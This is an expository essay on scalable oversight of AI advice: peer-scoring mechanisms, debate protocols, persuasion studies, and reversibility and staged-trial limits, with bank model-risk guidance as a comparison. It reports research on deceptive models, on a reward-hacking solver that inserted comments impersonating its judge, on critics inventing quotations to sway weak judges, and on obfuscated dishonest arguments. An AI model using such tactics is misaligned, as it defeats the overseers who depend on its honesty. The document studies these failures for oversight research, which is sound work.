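In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask how well an overseer could steer AI systems by rewards alone, without knowing what the systems want or can do. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to design rules, such as those of an auction, so that self-interested people behave as the designer wishes. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a system can hide an ability but can't fake one.

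Their main result is a revelation principle. If some set of rules could produce a behaviour, the overseer can also produce it with rules under which each system does best by reporting its aims and abilities honestly and then following instructions. They also work out exactly which behaviour is achievable. Roughly, the rewards must make obedience the best choice after each report, and the honest report the best of those the system can give.

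With a single system, testing may not help the overseer. In one of their models, where more capable systems are also more biased, the overseer does no better by testing systems before deciding what to permit than by giving them all the same permissions.

With two or more systems, peer scoring can produce any behaviour they are capable of, as long as different kinds of system hold different beliefs about their peers. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, two systems should act only if some fact is true, but both would rather act regardless. If the fact is true, both see the signal H. If it is false, one, chosen at random, sees L and the other sees H. A system that sees H thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other also saw H, while a system that sees L is certain that the other saw H.

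The overseer scores each report with a variant of the Brier score in which higher is better. A system that saw H expects to score 5/9 if it reports honestly and 1/3 if it lies, while a system that saw L expects 1 and 7/9. The overseer also rewards the systems just enough to cancel their preference for acting, and penalizes any action that doesn't fit the reports. The systems then act correctly every time, even though the overseer never observes the fact.

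Another scheme uses disagreement between advisers. Suppose two advisers know the true effect on rents, but one wants to overstate it by two percentage points and the other wants to understate it by two. The overseer knows only that their biases are equal and opposite. A reward based only on the gap between their answers can bring both within 0.2 points of the truth, and a different setting can bring them closer still.

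These results assume a lot of knowledge. For peer scoring, the overseer must know each kind of system's preferences and its beliefs about the others, and must be able to offer unlimited rewards and penalties at no cost. Bergemann and colleagues call the result a benchmark. They also leave open how to rule out other equilibria, so the systems might still settle on one in which they answer dishonestly.

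### Training models on each other's answers

Nobody has a list of a language model's beliefs about other models, so Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have a small model estimate the probabilities. They call this model the expert, although it may know far less than the models it scores. The expert estimates how likely one model's answer is, first from the question alone and then after reading a second model's answer. If reading the second answer raises the probability from 10% to 25%, the second model scores $\ln 2.5$, or 0.92, and if it lowers the probability from 10% to 5%, the score is −0.69.

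Qiu and colleagues prove that when all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives them a higher score. If beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium in a large enough group. But for a four-option question with both of their measures of variation in beliefs set to 1, their bound requires about 1,500 models and as many experts to keep the possible gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% confidence.

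Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Retraining it to prefer answers with high peer scores restored most of the lost accuracy, even with only one expert, a model with 135 million parameters. Having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly worked less well. In other tests, direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scores could still identify deception when the size gap was over a hundredfold.

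Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert does well because it can't solve the problem itself. It has to rely on the other model's answer, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

The method can fail when at least half of the models are deceptive. In groups of four models with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a smaller expert, honest models still scored higher at an even split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

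The scores also worked much better in some subjects than in others. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Housing policy and national strategy are probably closer to the humanities than to mathematics. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, but an expert that does well on mathematics may not do well on strategy.

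### Letting a model label its own examples

Mutual predictability can also work within one model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a set of labels, such as "true" and "false", that the model finds easy to predict from each other. For each claim $x_i$ with label $y_i$, they measure how likely the model finds the label after seeing all the other labelled claims, and add up the logarithms:

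$$\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims}).$$

Labelling every claim "true" would otherwise score well, so the score includes a penalty for contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs contradictions and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score.

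Models trained on these labels matched models trained on correct ones in tests of mathematical solutions and common misconceptions. Given pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the method identified the man's post 80% of the time, while human annotators did so 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant did as well as one trained with human labels, though it was worse at mathematics and coding.

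The method can't teach a model a standard it doesn't already have. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* suggests that this happens because coherence favours the labels that are simplest to describe given what the model learned in its original training.

Truth may not be the simplest pattern. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took political statements from a fact-checking website and tested whether methods could pick out the factually correct ones. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. All the methods also did worse on a mixture of mathematics and political value judgements, where a good method would be confident about the mathematics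 and unsure about the politics. Combining several methods helped only partly. The researchers used fairly small models and a variant of Wen's algorithm that takes less compute, so the full version might do better.

### Surprisingly popular answers among models

Language models can vote at little cost, so researchers have used them to test whether Prelec's methods improve on a simple majority vote, and so far they mostly don't. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* reports that on 871 code-review items judged by four models, the surprisingly popular rule and every version of the truth serum were about one percentage point less accurate than majority vote. The truth-serum versions did improve calibration.

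*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why the surprisingly popular rule gains little with models. The rule corrects for a human bias, which is that crowds underestimate how many people will give the right answer, and models show less of this bias. The paper instead proposes an inverse version of the rule that uses the correlations between models' answers across many questions. This version beat majority vote in the paper's tests.

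Taking the majority answer from several models doesn't always help either. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found that polling models at 25 times the cost of a single answer brought no consistent gain in accuracy on five benchmarks. But *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that in seven other comparisons, agreement between models from different developers was the best way to choose an answer. Most of that evidence comes from mathematics and science. In competition mathematics, wrong answers can be almost any number, so models that make mistakes rarely agree. But on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a subsidy will raise rents by more than 10%, all the models that get it wrong give the same answer.

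## Judging the argument instead of the answer

When several models give the same wrong answer, comparing their reasons may expose the mistake even though comparing their answers won't. An official who doesn't know whether a housing subsidy will create 30,000 jobs may still see that the memo predicting those jobs took a number from the wrong table, if someone points it out. Supporters of structured argument want a second AI system to point out such errors and to be rewarded for finding the weakest step in the argument.

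Courts work on a similar principle. Jurors can't investigate a fraud themselves, but they can watch a lawyer cross-examine the other side's witness about the accounts. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman describes the hope that every answer people rely on will rest on steps a human fully understood, so that nobody has to defer much to the model.

### From one large question to many small ones

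The simplest version is decomposition, in which a person splits a hard question into smaller ones and AI systems keep splitting those until a person can check each piece. The problem is that the pieces multiply quickly. If every question splits into five and the splitting goes six levels deep, there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ questions at the bottom.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to check only one path through such a tree. Two systems defend opposing answers. One breaks its case into claims, the other attacks the claim it considers weakest, and the first breaks that claim into smaller ones. After six rounds, the judge checks a single small claim and names a winner. Developers train both systems to win. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so that training will favour honest arguments.

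Chess shows why following one path through an argument could be enough. Proving by brute force that White is winning means examining every reply to every move. Two perfect players can show it in a single game, because Black would have taken any escape. Irving and colleagues used similar reasoning to prove that perfect debaters could lead a judge who checks only short computations to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. This class includes every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe.

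"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment, on a simple task. Two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw only six of them, and debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The paper leaves the question of whether debate works with human judges to later research.

### Arguing over 30,000 jobs

Suppose the housing memo also projects 30,000 new construction jobs. System A defends the projection and system B attacks it, in front of an official with no training in economics. A splits the projection into three claims: that the country builds 200,000 homes a year, that the subsidy will raise that by 10%, as a similar programme did abroad, and that each additional home built per year supports 1.5 jobs. Multiplying the three figures gives 30,000 jobs.

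B objects to the first claim, arguing that the 200,000 includes conversions of old buildings. The official checks the statistics office's table and finds that only 160,000 homes were newly built, which lowers the projection to 24,000. B then objects that the 1.5 jobs include workers at foreign suppliers. A quotes the page where the study excludes them, and the official reads it and keeps the figure.

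Next, B turns to the foreign programme. Building there rose by 10%, but interest rates fell sharply in the same year, and a building permit took six months there, compared with two years here. The official can look up all of this, and A concedes it. The two systems still disagree about how much of the 10% would carry over. A estimates an 8% rise, which means 19,200 jobs, and B estimates 2%, which means 4,800.

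The official cannot look up how much weight a foreign precedent deserves. The systems could split the question again, for example by asking how much building would have risen abroad without the programme, but nobody observed that. The debate has corrected an error of 6,000 jobs, and the official now knows that most of the remaining projection depends on one judgement. The official still has to make that judgement, and even a housing economist would have had little feedback on similar ones.

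### What happened when researchers tried it

Most experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 consultancy experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

Debate's early successes came in reading comprehension. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read, quoting passages as evidence. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, against 60% without help. Arnesen, Rein and Michael found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that training models to win these debates made the judges more accurate, while training lone advisers to persuade did not. But when Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tried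 debate that year on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of the early benefit probably came from quotations that gave judges information they didn't have.

Two newer experiments used claims closer to public controversy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had judges with differing prior beliefs assess factual claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, and recruited 507 people without expertise in them. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

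| Judges | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| People, science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
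| | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B (Carro and colleagues) | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate helped people in both experiments, and a single adviser didn't. The 16-point gain in the second looks less impressive when compared with guessing, which would score 50%. Going by the percentages, 53 of 92 judges ended up right, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Debate moved people away from false beliefs but left many of them unsure or wrong.

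Among AI judges, debate significantly helped GPT-5.2 and significantly hurt Gemma, a small open model. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse with debate, but the difference could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger judges had already learned most of the answers from their training data, so debate added little.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate works. One model solved programming or logic puzzles, a copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher with the critic than when a single adviser defended the solution. In the other two, where the critic made no difference, it was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge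 tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. With only five pairings, the study can't fully separate the effects of the critic's advantage and the judge's checking from the effect of general ability. A single critique brought nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

Debate may matter more in training, where a system has thousands of chances to learn what fools its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. Working alone, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

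Kenton and colleagues then added a critic that earned whatever the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge.

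### Questions without a hidden answer

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the answers and hid them from the judge, because otherwise they couldn't have measured accuracy. So the honest side always had a true answer to defend, and often a decisive fact to show. Debate should therefore help the official with the count of new homes and the definition of a job. The experiments give much less reason to expect it to help the official decide how much weight to give the foreign precedent, where neither system has a decisive fact to show.

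Carro and several of the same colleagues did try questions with no agreed answer in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). Models argued more persuasively for positions they had favoured beforehand. This would help an overseer if the models' prior opinions were usually right, but the experiment couldn't test that because there were no agreed answers to check them against. Kenton and colleagues expect that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery and plausible talk when there is no objective answer.

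### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate can fail even when a question has a definite answer. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people over physics problems, such as how a floating iceberg or a ball on a string behaves. They had blocked several dishonest tactics. For example, to stop a debater from changing the meaning of an earlier statement, they let the opponent question a saved copy of that debater, which didn't know how the debate had continued.

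Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few false steps and neither side knows which steps are false. The debater picks a sub-claim that sounds relevant and would support the false answer, but has about an even chance of being true, and then repeats this many times. Together, the sub-claims can support almost any conclusion, though some of them will turn out false. They could build such arguments for all the physics questions they studied.

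One example is a number that is the product of two huge secret primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but no publicly known method finds them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, splits the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges, and makes a separate claim for each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that one of the ten claims is false but, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, can do no better than guess which one at random. Nine times out of ten the guess is wrong, and the judge sees the dishonest debater defend a true claim.

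Requiring the critic to find the flaw doesn't solve this, because an honest argument can look the same as a dishonest one. In both cases, one side thinks a long argument is probably sound and the other suspects an error somewhere. If one of an argument's 100 steps is false, a judge who checks steps at random must check 95 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it, so the debate saves almost no work.

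Barnes and Christiano also point out that experts can often be 90% sure of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. An economist may feel that a foreign programme wouldn't work here because she has studied many such programmes. In a debate, she would have to replace that experience with a long chain of explicit claims, and she might not find the error in an opponent's chain.

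### Putting probabilities on the steps

The proof by Irving and colleagues avoids the problem only by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this assumption, but requires debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. Brown-Cohen explains in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own calculation is short.

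Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what the critic has to do. The prover, Alice, still splits her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, doesn't have to find the false one and only states how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high. They repeat this on the chosen sub-claim until they reach something a person can judge. Leaving aside how the stakes change between rounds, Alice's payoff when she says "too low" is

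$$\text{truth of the sub-claim} - \text{Bob's probability},$$

where the truth counts as 1 or 0. When she says "too high", the sign is reversed.

In the example of the secret primes, Bob gives each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of being empty but says there is no chance that all ten are empty. These estimates are consistent because exactly one range contains the smaller factor. Bob therefore rejects Alice's conclusion without knowing where the flaw in her argument is. If Alice picks a range and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so on average she gains nothing.

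Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in this game, an honest Alice can secure a positive average payoff against any Bob if her argument meets two conditions. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can hold her average payoff close to what her correct answers earn, using a comparable amount of computing. So if training reaches the right kind of equilibrium and the conditions nearly always hold, Alice's answers are almost always correct.

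One condition is that Alice can answer every sub-claim she puts forward. The other is stability, meaning that small doubts about the parts must not add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each sub-claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most $\rho\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\rho$ means a sturdier argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the positive studies, so $\rho$ is 4. A thirty-year strategy that fails if any one of its forty assumptions fails has a $\rho$ of 40.

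The computing required rises quickly as arguments become more fragile. Alice's guaranteed payoff is $1/\rho^{d+1}$ for an argument $d$ levels deep. With three levels, it is 1/256 if $\rho$ is 4 and 1/10,000 if $\rho$ is 10. Bob's probabilities have to be accurate enough to make such small payoffs detectable, which takes about 1,500 times as much computing in the second case as in the first, all else being equal. The protocol rejects a correct argument if the only available versions of it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, since the judge couldn't have told that argument from a false one. Their first definition of stability contained an error that invalidated the main theorem, and a July 2026 version corrects it.

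The proofs also treat human judgement of the smallest claims as correct by definition. This is harmless for the number of new homes, because the official can read it in a table. For the foreign precedent, however, the theorem guarantees only that the debate will reach the conclusion that follows from the official's own opinion. Sub-claims that depend on each other are also harder to put back together. Bob has to estimate all their combinations, and the work this takes grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims.

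### Persuasive systems on both sides

A judge in a debate also has to resist two very good persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it for around 14 minutes with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. AI still moved people's ratings by 4.6 points more than these debaters did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

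The AI systems' advantage seems to come from saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how often it had done so. The effect on attitudes shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a median of ten months, but that doesn't help a judge in a debate, who decides straight away.

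Warning people that an AI is trying to persuade them may help a little. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people. Such a warning reduced a chatbot's effect by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale, while labelling it as AI had no effect. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), a similar warning didn't detectably weaken an AI system that was talking people out of conspiracy beliefs. A judge in a debate already knows that both sides want to win, so a warning may add little.

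An opposing AI might cancel the advantage in persuasion, since two copies of the same model should be equally persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this, because each conversation had only one persuader. Even if it did cancel, the correct side would win only if being correct gave it some further advantage. Two systems arguing at full length would also give the judge around 74 claims to check instead of 37.

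Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They wrote AI debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's arguments by adding jargon, logical fallacies, length or a repeated early impression. Among 369 judges, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right.

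Liu and colleagues kept the opponent's speeches unchanged, so it could not point out the tricks. A live opponent might do better. Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, although sharper judges may be better at both tasks. Judges were also right more often when the honest side spoke first (63% against 41%). But the same side always spoke first in any given story, so two easier stories may explain some of that gap.

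Limiting length is the most promising defence so far. It removed AI's advantage over the coached debaters, and Kenton and colleagues found that a cap of up to 150 words stopped their critic from overwhelming its judge. They acknowledge, however, that a critic may need more room to explain a subtle error. A critic can point out a wrong number of homes in one sentence, but explaining why a foreign housing programme is a poor guide would probably take more than 150 words.

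## Limiting what is done on claims that cannot be checked

Some researchers and regulators doubt that any substitute for a test is trustworthy enough for the largest decisions. They want oversight to limit what people do with an AI system's claims, even when nobody can settle whether to believe them. For example, an official who can't tell how much a foreign housing programme proves can still try the subsidy in one city before offering it to the whole country. Starting small doesn't make the AI's claims about the subsidy more believable, but it greatly reduces the harm if they are wrong.

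### Keeping AI to work that someone can test

The strictest limit is to use AI only where a test can catch its mistakes. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of systems that carry out research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that the clearest successes pair a language model with an automatic verifier. FunSearch, for example, has produced advances in mathematics by having a model propose programs and an evaluator run each one. By contrast, the developers of the chemistry agent ChemCrow reported that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it acted as its own judge. Ding and colleagues rank checks from formal proof at the top, through running code and physical experiments, down to human judgement and the model's own opinion.

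People can sometimes make a task checkable by narrowing it. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of research on waste heat in cities, let AI screen papers because a reviewer could check any decision against clear criteria. But when the AI collected papers that discussed feedback effects, there was no clear rule for which ones belonged. The review then counted only papers that reported a feedback parameter or gave enough information to derive one. This made the AI's choices checkable, though a narrower rule can also exclude useful papers.

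In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) turn this into a general procedure they call contract-first decomposition. A task goes to an AI agent only if someone can verify the result precisely. Otherwise, the system splits the task until each piece can be verified with an available check, and it can reserve some pieces for people. In the memo's projection of 30,000 construction jobs, the number of new homes would meet this requirement. The official would still have to judge how much weight to give the foreign precedent, because that cannot be verified precisely.

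This approach can exclude a very good system. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) distinguishes what an AI workflow can achieve from what an organisation has enough evidence to delegate safely. By a standard statistical rule, if experts check $n$ randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about $3/n$. Three hundred outputs without an error would therefore support a limit of 1%. For strategies about 2060, experts have no outcomes to check against, so $n$ is zero and will remain so for decades, however good the system becomes.

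### Steps that people can take back

Tomašev and colleagues also sort tasks by reversibility. A user can delete an email that an agent has drafted, but may not be able to reverse a sent email, a trade or the erasure of a database. They recommend tighter control over tasks that may be irreversible.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI, bases an AI's autonomy on how hard its output is to check and how much harm an error would do. If an output is hard to verify and an error could have serious legal, financial or safety consequences, the task is "AI-restricted". If the consequences are smaller, the AI gets the lowest tier of autonomy in the framework's matrix. A system can earn more autonomy only through evidence from the same type of task. This rule is sensible for customer letters, but it amounts to a permanent restriction for a thirty-year strategy, because the evidence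 needed to lift it never becomes available.

Simple arithmetic shows why reversibility matters so much. Suppose a recommendation has probability $p$ of being right, gains $G$ if it is right and loses $L$ if it is wrong. Following it pays on average only if

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

Suppose the housing subsidy would gain the country 1 billion euros if the memo is right and lose it 4 billion if the memo is wrong. The loss is large because no government dares to withdraw a benefit that 400,000 households count on. Adopting the subsidy is then worthwhile only if the memo has more than an 80% chance of being right. If a trial in one city costs 50 million euros and always reveals whether the subsidy works, the trial is worth running if the memo has more than a 5% chance of being right.

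However, real trials can mislead, and a small first step protects the country only to the extent that its results predict what the larger step will do. Landlords may hold off raising rents until they know the subsidy is permanent, so a bad scheme may look good in its first year. If one in five bad schemes passes the trial, and good schemes always pass, the memo needs a 47% chance of being right instead of 5%.

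### Choosing a plan that suits many forecasts

Robust decision making, a method associated with the American research institute RAND, is meant to make decisions depend less on any one forecast. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how analysts run models hundreds or thousands of times to see how each plan performs across a range of plausible futures. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) warns that searching for predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, in a fast-changing world. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) makes the same case for climate policy.

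Suppose an AI writes a memo advising a country to spend 6 billion euros on a chip plant, to keep its car factories running if its suppliers are blockaded. The decision seems to depend on the chance of a long blockade in the next ten years, which nobody can check. Analysts could instead estimate what three plans would cost in three futures. The table gives invented figures in billions of euros over ten years. A plan's regret is how much more it costs than the cheapest plan in the same future.

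| Plan | No disruption | Six-month disruption | Long blockade | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the plant now | 6 | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| Keep a stockpile of chips | 1 | 3 | 30 | 18 |
| Keep a stockpile and prepare to build | 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

Under the third plan, the country pays for designs, a site and trained engineers, but builds only if warning signs appear. This plan is not the cheapest in any of the three futures, but it has the smallest maximum regret. Compared with the stockpile alone, it costs 1 billion more without a long blockade and saves 14 billion with one, so it is cheaper on average if the chance of a long blockade is above one in fifteen. Compared with building now, it saves 4 billion without a long blockade and costs 4 billion more with one, so it is cheaper on average if the chance is below one half. An official who puts the chance at 10% and another who puts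 it at 40% can therefore agree on this plan without agreeing on the chance.

The method still relies on the model that produced the costs. If an AI system built that model and wrongly assumed that the plant could run without imported chemicals, every run would overstate how useful the plant would be in a blockade. The list of futures may also leave out the one that happens. The method reduces the need to check the forecast but increases the need to check the assumptions that all the runs share.

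### How American bank supervisors handle model risk

Banks have long relied on models that nobody can test immediately. A bank may use a model to estimate how much it would lose on its mortgages in a severe recession, then have to wait years for a recession to check the estimate against. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced the 2011 guidance that had been the main US supervisory guidance on such models.

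The revised guidance describes three parts of validation. To assess conceptual soundness, the bank examines the model's design, assumptions and data, including its builders' judgements. For the mortgage model, a reviewer might ask why it assumes that house prices never fall by more than 20%. In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's outputs with what happened, for example by checking its estimates of losses in ordinary years. In ongoing monitoring, the bank checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

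Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, the Federal Reserve's guidance suggests telling those affected about the model's limitations and either restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also recommends stricter oversight for models that influence larger decisions, and critical review by independent experts with enough standing to get things changed. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that substantial risk can remain even with these measures.

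Banks don't have to follow the guidance, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of these systems.

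The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that sets no enforceable requirements. The title is the OCC's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology. For example, a crude program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework also lists reversibility among the factors a bank may consider, and describes having a person approve an output before anyone uses it.

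A language model's strategy memo therefore falls outside the April guidance, and the November framework offers examiners only suggestions for it. The three parts of validation would also be harder to apply. A reviewer can list the mortgage model's assumptions, but not every assumption behind a language model's recommendation to expand into a new country. The bank could still ask the system to state its main assumptions. It could also compare the system's early predictions with events and limit how much money depends on them.

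### Working through a strategy memo

For example, the stated goal in the chip memo is that by the end of 2036 the new plant will supply 30% of the chips in the country's cars and leave the country safer from a blockade. In that form, nobody could catch a mistake until 2036. The ministry asks the system for predictions with earlier dates, and decides before spending any money which results would make it stop.

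| Date | The system's prediction | Probability | The ministry stops funding the plant if |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | An established chipmaker agrees to run the plant and pay a fifth of its cost | 80% | No chipmaker has agreed by the end of 2028 |
| End of 2028 | Carmakers sign contracts for half the planned output, at no more than 15% above import prices | 65% | The contracts cover less than a quarter |
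| End of 2032 | The plant is selling chips, and at least 70% of those it makes work | 60% | Fewer than half work by the end of 2033 |
| End of 2036 | The plant supplies 30% of the chips in the country's cars | 45% | Not applicable |

An early prediction is useful only if it would probably fail if the plan were bad. Suppose the ministry thinks the plan has an even chance of being sound, and that a chipmaker would sign up for 80% of sound plans but only 40% of unsound ones. A signature raises the chance that the plan is sound to 67%, and a refusal lowers it to 25%. If the system had predicted only that the ministry would invite bids by March, the ministry would have learned almost nothing from the prediction's success. A system that chooses its own predictions may choose easy ones, so the ministry should write some of them itself.

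Writing down the stopping conditions early also guards against the ministry's reluctance to stop. By 2033, the plant's workers, its suppliers and the minister who opened it will have reasons to keep it going, and someone will always be able to argue that one more year would fix the faulty chips.

The memo's timetable has construction starting in 2029, so the ministry can take a smaller first step without causing a delay. It could spend 100 million euros a year for two years on maintaining a stockpile of chips, and 50 million a year on designs, training and an option to buy a site. If it gives up at the end of 2028, it will have lost 300 million euros, a twentieth of the plant's price. It can sell the remaining chips and let the option lapse.

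The ministry still can't check whether the plant makes the country safer. If no blockade happens by 2036, nobody will know whether the plant discouraged one or whether none was ever likely. If a blockade does happen, people will see whether the car factories keep running, but not how the country would have fared if it had spent the 6 billion euros on an alliance. They may also disagree about how much added safety would justify the money. Even if every prediction in the table comes true, that would mainly show that the system can predict how chip plants get built. It would be weak evidence that the country needed one, and accuracy over two years may not carry over to ten.

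### Human advisers are hard to check too

If the ministry rejects the memo, it still has to decide about chips, probably on the advice of people whose claims are just as hard to test. Ozzie Gooen, who develops tools for forecasting and decision analysis, argues that anyone suspicious of AI advice on strategy should be equally suspicious of most human advice. Gooen expects the best AI systems to get mediocre results on early tests of strategic judgement, and most prominent people to refuse to take such tests. Switching to an AI adviser would be an improvement if it became more reliable than the experts people now defer to, and safer to take advice from, even if it remained far from perfect.

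Human experts have a poor record of predicting recessions and disagree over the same data, which supports this. An AI system is also easier to examine in some ways, because an overseer can question it in fresh sessions, whereas a human adviser would remember the earlier questions.

Gooen proposes increasing reliance on AI strategic advice gradually. A reader replied that such advice is so hard to test that people may never become confident enough to use it. Gooen agreed that testing is difficult but suggested prediction markets as one reasonable test. Such tests measure how well an adviser does on questions with outcomes, but the ministry's hardest question has no outcome to check an answer against.

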